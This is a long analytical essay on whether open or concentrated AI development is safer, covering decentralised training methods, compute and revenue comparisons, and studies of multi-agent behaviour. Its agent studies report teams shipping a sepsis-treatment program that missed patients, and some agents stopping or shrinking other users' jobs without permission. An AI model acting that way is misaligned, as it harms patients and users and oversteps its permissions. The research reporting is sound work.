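The main objection to open development is that each additional builder is another chance for someone to build a disastrous system. Defenders of open development answer that if there is only one builder and its system turns out badly, nobody else will have a comparable system to resist it with.

If ten builders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a disastrous system, they must contain about 89 per cent of those systems to keep the overall risk at the 20 per cent a single builder would pose. With 100 builders, they must contain about 99 per cent. Having more builders is safer only if containment improves faster than the number of dangerous systems grows.

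If builders all adapt the same open-weight model, their AIs would share its faults. That would leave fewer independent chances of disaster, but the AIs used to detect a fault might have it too.

Containment is also harder in some fields than in others. Goertzel concedes that an attacker may need only a brief advantage in one field, while defenders have to be good at everything. He imagines a group using an AI a tenth as intelligent as his network to design a deadly pathogen, then waiting in a bunker while it spreads, at which point a better AI could not undo the release.

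### How AI agents behave in groups

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether AI agents working in groups correct one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. It repeated the experiments with five of Anthropic's models.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, it had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety target. That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treated nobody without sepsis, so the agents had to choose between safety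 and cost.

Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A team's safety was therefore hard to predict from the model's ability or from its results on another task.

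In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. These differences accounted for about 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage, but much less in the news task. Group chat, mutual review and telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

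This weakens the hope that more agents will automatically mean more checking. But the programmers were colleagues with assigned tasks, and because they followed instructions closely, they had a reason to leave other agents' work alone. A rival company or an outside critic has its own reasons to look for faults.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the conditions of an open network by giving agents different users to serve. It used five models from three developers and 77 scenarios, in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In each scenario, it compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

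The separate agents did worse in all four settings. Teams using Claude Opus 5 that shared a computing budget and could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single coordinator. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per trial, and trials with this interference usually scored higher. This result is a problem for Peterson and colleagues, who rely on voluntary cooperation to produce good results.

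Neither study tested whether a group could stop a powerful AI with bad aims. Both compared groups with a single agent that behaved reasonably well, whereas advocates of open development fear that the single agent, or its owner, will behave badly. Paliskara and colleagues also measured how well users' needs were met, which is only an indirect measure of safety. The experiments are better evidence about how to organise a group than about whether the world should have one AI or many.

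A leader did not always solve that narrower problem. When agents shared an order or booking, letting only a lead agent complete it worked about as well as rerunning the failed trials. With Opus 5, the user's request survived in 47 per cent of trials with a lead and 46 per cent with reruns. A rule that stopped any agent from completing the order before it had read its messages raised the figure to 73 per cent. Goertzel could write such a rule into his network's protocol. Agents that meet by chance on the internet may have no common protocol, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that they can't be relied on to have a leader either.

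## How far training over the internet can go

Whether machines scattered across the internet could train a frontier model depends on how much data they must exchange and how many of them someone can gather. In 2001, James Rogers thought slow connections would rule out nearly every design. Engineers have since reduced the data exchanged so much that gathering enough machines is now the harder problem.

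### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

When several nodes train one model in the usual way, each holds a full copy and works on a different part of a batch of text. Each node calculates how every parameter should change. The nodes then exchange and average their results and all make the same update, which keeps the copies identical. No node can begin the next batch until the exchange is complete.

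Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, works out what this would mean over home connections. The example is a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates. Each update contains a 32-bit number for every parameter, and a node must both send and receive it. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, one exchange takes

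671 billion × 32 bits × 2 ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or a little over eight days. All 235,000 exchanges would take more than 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many.

### Training apart and averaging the results

Researchers at Google DeepMind reduced the number of exchanges with a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds.

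1. Every node starts the round with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for a fixed number of updates, called inner steps. The copies drift apart during this time.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives a list of how far every parameter has moved.
4. The nodes exchange these lists and average them.
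5. They apply the average to the model they all started from. This is the outer step, and it gives every node the same model again.

If a parameter starts the round at θ and has the values θ₁ to θ_M on the M nodes after the inner steps, its average movement is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M.

The simplest outer step subtracts Δ from θ, which is the same as averaging the copies. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two nodes finish with 0.90 and 0.80. The average movement is 0.15, so the new value is 0.85. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. A parameter that had been falling for several rounds would therefore end somewhat below 0.85. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

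Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported that eight workers using DiLoCo did as well as workers that exchanged every update, while communicating 500 times less. In Epoch AI's example, taking 500 training steps between exchanges would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470.

A node can also round each 32-bit number to 4 bits before sending it, which makes every message eight times smaller.

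| Method | Exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update, 32 bits | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| Every 500 steps, 32 bits | 470 | 8.3 days | 11 years |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 470 | 25 hours | 16 months |

### Sending only the largest changes

Covenant-72B compressed its messages much further. It divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096, and each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits can number 4,096 positions. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

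Each participant kept a running total of the small changes it had not yet sent and added it to the next round's changes, so a parameter that moved slightly in the same direction every time would eventually be among the 64. Engineers call this error feedback.

*Covenant-72B* reports that participants trained in 20-minute rounds of 30 inner steps, then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating. They therefore spent about 94.5 per cent of their time training. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier training run over the internet, the figure was about 82 per cent with a model one-seventh the size.

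The connection speeds given for Covenant-72B are hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. The stated limits are 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But a participant's compressed contribution was about 2 gigabytes, and everyone had to download everyone else's. Downloading 16 contributions in 70 seconds requires about 3.6 gigabits per second. The figures would be consistent if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. Rented data-centre machines often have connections that fast, but few homes do.

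Each participant's download also grows with the number of contributors. With 10,000 contributors, each would have to download about 20 terabytes per round unless other machines combined the contributions first. Compression has made internet training practical for about 20 well-connected participants, but a much larger network would need a different way to share results.

### Training while the data travels

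In ordinary DiLoCo, every node stops training during an exchange. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the connection carries a steady flow instead of a burst. Nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a few steps later. Epoch AI estimates that combining this with DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold.

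Overlapping hides the delay but does not reduce the number of bits sent. In the 4-bit version of the 671-billion-parameter example, each exchange occupies a 60-megabit connection for 25 hours, so the run takes at least 16 months. To finish in 100 days, every node would need about 300 megabits per second in each direction. Many offices and some homes have that, so bandwidth alone does not rule out a model of this size.

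Memory might limit the size of models that can be trained over the internet. In DiLoCo, every node holds the whole model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters takes up 1.3 terabytes, far more memory than any home computer has, and training needs extra data on top of that.

### Splitting the model across nodes

Pipeline parallelism avoids the memory problem by giving each node only a few of the model's layers. The first node processes some text and sends its results to the second, and so on to the last, which compares the model's prediction with the real text. An error signal then passes back along the chain, and each node uses it to adjust its own layers.

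This replaces one large exchange per round with constant small ones. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that these exchanges take less time relative to calculation as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data each node sends but roughly quadruples its calculation, so a slow connection delays a large model proportionately less than a small one.

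Developers also compress the results that pass between nodes. Steffen Cruz of the company Macrocosmos describes a 100-billion-parameter test in which compression cut each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At 60 megabits per second, this reduces the transfer time from 19 seconds to a third of a second. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz argues that splitting the model is the only way to open training to ordinary computer owners, because a network in which every machine holds a full copy cannot train a model too big for its smallest machine.

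The company Pluralis used both approaches for Pluralis-8B, a model it trained over the internet in May and June 2026. It split the model into seven stages and gave copies of each stage to several nodes. To keep those copies similar, the nodes averaged a random 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background. *Agora* explains that this is enough because parameters move only slightly at each step, so an average that is a few steps old is still useful. When the average arrived, each node added the correction to its current parameters instead of overwriting them, which preserved the updates it had made in the meantime.

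In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Peter Toth and Dan Oprisa of Spheroid Labs (2026) propose removing the error signal that links the nodes. They give each part of the model its own version of the task, so that a worker can train one part without waiting for the rest. In a small test on Wikipedia text, their model had a prediction error of 1.36, against about 1.32 for an ordinary model. When they simulated an unreliable network, the error was almost the same as with perfect participation if 86 per cent of updates arrived in time, but rose by about a fifth if only 22 per cent did. The method is promising, but these models were tiny compared with Covenant-72B, so there is little evidence yet that it works at useful sizes.

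Many large models now use a mixture of experts, which makes them harder to train on networks where each node holds a full copy. Each token passes through only a small part of the model, which saves computation, but the nodes still have to exchange changes to all the parameters. A model with 535 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them for each token needs about as much calculation as an ordinary 23-billion-parameter model, but its nodes have to send 23 times as much data.

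### The price in quality

A node that trains alone for 500 steps receives no updates from the others during that time, and training becomes less efficient as more nodes join. Epoch AI calculates from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one node to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

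If every further eightfold increase in the number of nodes divides efficiency by another 1.5, the penalty for N nodes is 1.5 raised to the power log₈ N. For 10,000 nodes the penalty is about 6, so the network would do as much useful training as about 1,700 perfectly connected nodes. Each doubling of the number of nodes would increase useful work by 75 per cent instead of 100.

Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and it may be too high for large models. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* compared training on eight loosely connected groups of chips with ordinary training, for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. It found no meaningful difference at any size, and concluded that the method does relatively better as models grow. The penalty also depends on the number of complete copies of the model, which can be much smaller than the number of machines. If 10,000 machines each held a sixteenth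 of a model, they would make up 625 copies, and the same formula would give a penalty of about 3.5. Nobody has published a test with close to that many copies, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo for its own hardware, where the main problem is broken chips. If each of 1.2 million chips failed once a year, one would fail about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, ordinary training did useful work 58 per cent of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Decoupled DiLoCo raised this to 88 per cent by letting each group of chips continue when another stopped. The same flexibility lets Google add spare chips during a run. In one test, quadrupling the number of chips for half of the computation cut the training time by 38 per cent.

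### The largest runs so far

Volunteers were training models together by 2021. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models*, one community trained a model on consumer hardware in 22 days, while a standard eight-chip server would have needed more than three months. Later runs have been much larger.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
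| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable graphics card |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | Nobody outside the project |

The early results were weak. INTELLECT-1 scored 33 per cent and Consilience 24 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Slow connections probably don't explain this, because Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about as capable overall as a small Qwen model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of computation.

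Covenant-72B scored 67 per cent on MMLU. K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, both scored about 66. They did a little better than Covenant-72B on tests of common sense, and both had trained on more text. The different training data make the comparison inexact, but it suggests that training over the internet did not make the model much worse. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. In issue 449 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2026) thought people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026."

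Finding participants was already a constraint. The run could use up to 20 contributions per round but averaged 16.9, and the team had to lengthen its training schedule because fewer people took part than planned. An average of 24.4 participants submitted work each round, and the network left out about 30 per cent of submissions, partly to filter out poor work and partly to have replacements ready. The 94.5 per cent efficiency figure does not count this unused work.

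### What home machines can contribute

Pluralis-8B is the best test of training on consumer hardware. It trained for 40 days with help from 330 contributors' machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. The pooled machines processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data-centre cluster would have, and the model was nearly as good as one from a centralised run. In smaller experiments, training still worked when machines differed tenfold in speed, and quality suffered only when fewer than about 85 per cent of them took part in the averaging. This is strong evidence that machines can constantly join and leave without ruining a run.

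Pluralis also did much of the work itself. It ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps on its own nodes, and always supplied the nodes for the first and last stages. At full size, the network had about 60 outside nodes and 44 from Pluralis. Outside machines needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, which excludes most home computers.

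Of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join the Pluralis-8B run, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis had attracted more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards to an earlier run, so a larger network is clearly possible. But Pluralis-8B's network averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, while Epoch AI puts the largest data centres of late 2025 at about 3 × 10²⁰. Matching one of them would take about 3.5 million nodes like those in the Pluralis network, even if adding nodes did not reduce quality.

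### Why parameter counts mislead

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training used less than a five-hundredth as much computation. Macrocosmos trained it for about two days and then stopped to save money, since it only wanted to show that the system worked. Training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of a data-centre cluster. After every 100 minutes of training, the nodes spent 22 minutes combining their results, which lowered the overall speed to about 53 per cent. At 9,000 tokens a second, the network would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. Macrocosmos rented all 48 chips itself, from several providers, so the run is better evidence about training over slow connections than about cooperation between independent owners.

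Cruz emphasises that a complete copy of Orion's model costs $20 an hour to run, while one Covenant participant's chips cost about $50 an hour. This makes Orion cheaper to join, but it does not make training cheaper, because the two networks got roughly the same amount of computation for each dollar. Orion's three copies cost $60 an hour and performed about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, while twenty Covenant participants cost $1,000 an hour and performed about 8 × 10¹⁶.

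Other announcements omit the amount of training. 0G, a company that sells decentralised computing, advertises a training framework tested at 107 billion parameters. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a 2026 demonstration in which four nodes connected over the internet trained a 176-billion-parameter model. Both suggest that nodes can handle models of that size, but a model must also be trained on enough text to become useful.

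The most ambitious plan came from Teutonic, the Bittensor subnet that had trained Covenant-72B before Covenant AI left. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that Teutonic had promised a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. If the model used all its parameters for every token, training it on as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than two and a half years on Covenant's network. A mixture-of-experts model would take less compute because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

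From June to August, Teutonic instead held a contest to improve a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Each competitor worked alone and could use any method to train the current best version further. If the result predicted text reliably better, it became the new best version. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I* lists 2,163 attempts, of which 203 succeeded. The winning model scored 75 per cent on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, but competitors chose their own training data and nobody documented whether it included the test questions.

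Contests like this need almost no bandwidth, since a competitor only downloads one model and uploads another. But they do not combine the competitors' computing power. Ten times as many people would make ten times as many attempts, each still limited to one competitor's computing power. Most of the work also went into versions that lost.

### Work that suits scattered machines better

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute over the internet than the earlier stage of training on text. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which a machine can do on its own. The text it sends back is tiny compared with a list of changes to billions of parameters.

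In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters over the internet. The machines that produced attempts at tasks used four times as much computing power as those that adjusted the model. The machines producing attempts still had to download each new version of the model, which takes about 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second if each parameter takes 16 bits. Systems of this kind therefore let machines keep working with a version a few training steps out of date.

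INTELLECT-2 started from a model that someone else had trained and released, so it does not show that a network of computers connected over the internet can do all of a model's training. Prime Intellect also moved to an ordinary cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3. Still, such a network could do more of developers' training work as they rely more on reinforcement learning.

### The gap in computing power

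Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth would probably not prevent much larger runs. INTELLECT-1 had used only two simple techniques to reduce communication: 100 inner steps between synchronizations and 8-bit numbers. Using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of the changes could allow a model eight times larger to be trained over the same connections. Since the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the model's size, the computation would grow about 64-fold. Overlapping communication with computation could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation.

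Together these steps would raise training compute from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI also considers frontier-scale runs technically feasible, but this total is well below the 2025 frontier, and reaching that frontier would require further techniques or faster connections.

Computing power was a much bigger obstacle. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that pace, a 1,000-fold gap would close in five years and a 2,000-fold gap in five and a half, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

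Decentralised runs did not keep up that pace in 2026. Twentyfold growth from Consilience would have meant a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³, and none of the later runs with published token counts came near 6 × 10²⁴. If frontier runs grew another fivefold, they went from 1,000 times the size of the largest decentralised run to about 3,000 times. A single large project could restore the trend, so one slow year does not prove it is over.

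Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the largest network, which trained Covenant-72B. It estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But with 20 contributors, the run's published settings give about 236 million tokens every 21 minutes, or 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. That would be nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

A simpler alternative for open projects is to find one large donor. Marin, a project begun at Stanford University that publishes its code and data as it goes, started training a 535-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in August 2026. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated computing time for the run. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the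 plan called for about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 11 large Nvidia systems over three months. Those systems contain 792 chips in total, and this one gift was enough to plan a run more than five times the size of Covenant-72B.

### Could a network gather enough machines?

Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project to date. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 30 times the speed of Covenant's network. A training network at that speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. But Folding@home's computers, like SETI@home's, worked on separate pieces of the problem, and they would have been much less efficient at training a model.

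Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's specialised computers and their buildings at about $30 billion. Those computers cannot train AI, but the same money would pay for a one-gigawatt data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier training run in 2025.

Renting that much capacity piecemeal would be expensive. At Covenant's cost of about $1,000 an hour for 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, matching a frontier data centre for 100 days would cost roughly $9 billion. A sixfold loss of quality would raise that to $54 billion. More efficient number formats and bulk discounts would lower both figures, but a network would still need billions of dollars for a single model, while a company could build the data centre for $30 billion and reuse it.

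In principle, enough chips exist for a distributed network to match the largest data centres. In December 2025 the world had AI chips equal to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and the largest data centres had about 300,000 each, or 2 per cent of the total. A network with a sixfold quality penalty would need 1.8 million to match one of them. If its chips also ran at 63 per cent efficiency, as in the Pluralis run, it would need 2.9 million, or 18 per cent of the world's total. Some chips are idle at any given time, but owners would have to make that many available for months.

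Epoch AI estimates from the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. It considers them unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. That conclusion seems sound because the upper estimate requires a network to attract as much investment as Bitcoin, and the slow growth in 2026 further supports it.

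### What would change the forecast

Money could expand training over the internet faster than anything else. If a few cloud companies or governments lent whole data centres to a shared run, most of the technical problems would shrink, because the data centres would have fast connections and there would be few copies of the model to keep in sync. A digital currency that paid as well for training as Bitcoin does for mining could attract many smaller chip owners, but it would have to outbid the AI companies that rent the same chips.

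If developers came to use nearly all of their training computation for reinforcement learning, a network could use far more of the world's idle machines, including some too slow for ordinary training. But someone would still have to supply a strong model to start from.

The forecast is also sensitive to growth rates. Starting from a 3,000-fold gap, decentralised runs would catch up with frontier runs in a little under six years if the old trends resumed. If decentralised runs grew only tenfold a year while frontier runs grew fivefold, it would take nearly twelve years. If both grew fivefold a year, decentralised runs would never catch up.

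Large companies are also planning much bigger runs, split across several of their own sites linked by fast private cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt training run for a model with 72 trillion parameters that uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Training it on 2,000 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B took.

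## Who can use the internet's knowledge and users

Mahoney counted knowledge and users, as well as computers, among the internet's resources. A distributed project that is short of chips might still win if it alone could use that knowledge and reach those users. But closed companies have spent years collecting the same text and signing up the same people, and in most respects they have got further than the distributed projects.

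### Text that anyone can copy

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Anthropic trained it on more than a billion images and more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least nine times as many tokens as were used for Covenant-72B. Some of this data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from collections on the websites GitHub and Hugging Face. Anthropic's own crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, had been gathering material since March 2024.

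Open projects can copy public text just as easily. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared the summaries of eleven models and found that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, was in the same top size band as the frontier models, with more than 10 trillion tokens. The two sides differ much more in the data that takes money, effort or customers to get.

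| Source of training data | Claude Opus 5 | Three open projects (Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3) |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's own crawler | Yes | No |
| Commercial licences | Yes | No |
| The developer's users | Yes | No |

Developers fill in these forms themselves, and nobody audits them. The forms also record only whether a developer used a source, so a company that licensed one small archive gives the same answer as one that licensed thousands.

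Money matters because much of the world's writing isn't free to take. Anthropic says its crawler doesn't access pages behind passwords or paywalls and, where appropriate, follows site owners' instructions not to crawl. The company can pay for what the crawler misses, and it licenses text and images, obtains private datasets and buys physical texts. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* also lists data from crowd workers, who are hired online to do small tasks. If more site owners block crawlers, companies that can afford licences will gain an advantage over volunteers.

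So a project can keep its methods and model closed while using the internet's data, and it may disclose little even about what data it took. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 of the European summaries and has graded most of them. Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A for transparency, while Claude Opus 5 got a C and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ although anyone can download it, so a developer can release a model's parameters without being open about its data.

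### What users teach a model

Web pages mostly record finished work. A coding session with an AI model also records what the person wanted, what the model tried, the errors that resulted and whether the person kept the result. Developers can train models on this record, for example by rewarding a model for the kind of answer people preferred. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions if users allow it, and on conversations users send in as feedback. OpenAI and Meta also report training on user data.

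The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see many of the conversations people have with it, because they run copies on their own machines or rent them from another company. The developer can collect some conversations by running its own service, as DeepSeek does, but it is then collecting data the same way a closed company does.

Humphrys hoped that strangers would build on one another's programs without seeing inside them. Closed companies now sell this ability by charging outside developers to connect their own software to a company's model. In March 2026 OpenAI's models were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute for such developers, or about 22 trillion a day (OpenAI, 2026). Most of that would make poor training text, since it includes repeated instructions and the models' own output. The developers are valuable to OpenAI mainly because they discover what people will pay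 for. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, writes that they build applications "for needs we would not have identified ourselves".

### What users pay for

By December 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The internet Mahoney wrote about in 2011 had about two billion users, so one closed company now deals directly with more than half that number.

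OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which computing power produces better models, better models make better products, and the products bring in users and revenue, which pays for more computing power. It was earning $2 billion a month in March, and by the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That is roughly $42 a year for each weekly user, while someone who lends an idle home computer to a distributed network spends about $130 a year on electricity.

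Anthropic has grown even faster. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the company's filing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. It also generated $3.9 billion in cash from its operations, the first time that cash flow was positive.

Customers' payments do not yet cover all of the companies' costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months and expects further losses. OpenAI's revenue did not grow between September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. Both companies depend on investors who expect much larger sales later. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round in March, far more than any distributed project has raised. That would pay for four one-gigawatt data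 centres at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion each.

Selling over the internet also makes a company less independent. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That would be around $1 billion of its first-half revenue.

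### What a sealed project would give up

A fully isolated project would have no customers and no internet connection. It would lose a lot, but some of the losses are easy to make up for.

Text is the easiest to replace. At about four characters a token, 10 trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The project could copy the data once, remove anything it considered dangerous and cut the connection. Its models would gradually fall out of date, but that matters much less for research on safe goals than for a product that answers questions about the news.

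A government could replace the income. Building one $30 billion data centre every year would cost less than OpenAI now takes in from its customers, although salaries, electricity and experiments would add to the bill. State money would also free the project from the pressure to release models early. But the project would lose a useful check on its judgement, because a ministry may keep funding a product that doesn't work after customers would have stopped paying for it.

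Feedback from users is harder for a sealed project to get. Anthropic may train on data from its employees' use of unreleased models, and a sealed project could do the same. Suppose it had 5,300 staff, as Anthropic did in September, and each made 100 requests a day. They would encounter a one-in-100,000 fault about five times a day, but a one-in-a-billion fault only about once in five years. A billion people making one request a day would encounter the rarer fault about once a day. Staff also make a narrower range of requests than the public does, so these figures overstate how many faults the sealed project would find. It could use AI models to simulate customers, but they would tend to miss requests that nobody had thought of.

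Simulated tasks work best where a computer can check the answer without users, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid. Friar reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. This shows that a model can do such work before the public uses it, but not that a sealed project could have built the model, since OpenAI has a billion users. Simulation helps much less with work such as negotiating, teaching or running a business, where the result depends on how real people respond.

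An isolated project can still use some outside tools. It can install ordinary software and keep copies of websites for its agents to practise on. But the copies won't change without warning as real websites do, and no stranger will answer an agent's email. An agent trained only on copies might therefore be unreliable on the real internet.

These losses depend a good deal on when the isolation begins. A company that has already earned its money, bought its chips and collected years of feedback could seal off its most advanced work and keep all of them. A team that is isolated from the start must find a patron to fund everything before it has results to show. The Singularity Institute's early plan was closer to the second case, against which Mahoney's argument is strongest.

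### Barak's argument that scale concentrates AI

If closed companies can use the internet so well, its growth may strengthen them. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, worries about this in *All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026). He compares today's AI with the mainframes of the 1960s, which were large, expensive computers from companies such as IBM. Californian hobbyists hoped computers would free people from big institutions, which seemed possible because the machines were becoming small and cheap. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

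Barak instead sees AI becoming more concentrated. According to scaling laws, models improve in regular patterns with more computing power and data, which favours whoever can assemble the most of both. AI systems are therefore getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. The few organisations that can afford them might capture all the economic value they create, and people might hand more control to AI to gain a military or commercial advantage. Barak fears that such concentration could be the "default path".

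Mahoney thought the task was too large for any single organisation, whereas Barak thinks its size keeps everyone else out. Recent events fit Barak's view better, because investors have been willing to fund the work in stages. But scaling laws only describe what more resources can achieve at a given time. Models with last year's abilities could still become cheap enough for a small company to run, so the strongest models could stay in a few data centres while many useful ones spread.

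Barak accepts that more computing produces more intelligence, but he does not think technology settles who will be in charge. He argues that legislators, institutions and the public can still choose how to balance efficiency, safety and personal freedom. He wants no single party to have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a careful laboratory or a well-behaved AI. His model is the American system of checks and balances, and he doubts that a centralised project would later give its power away. His argument supports spreading power deliberately, but it does not support the prediction that distributed AI will win by itself.

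### What agents did on Moltbook

The best evidence against Barak's default path would be a network of independent agents that became more capable as it grew. Moltbook is the largest public attempt so far to connect such agents. It opened in January 2026 as a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents may post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted more than two million registered accounts. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model operate its owner's computer.

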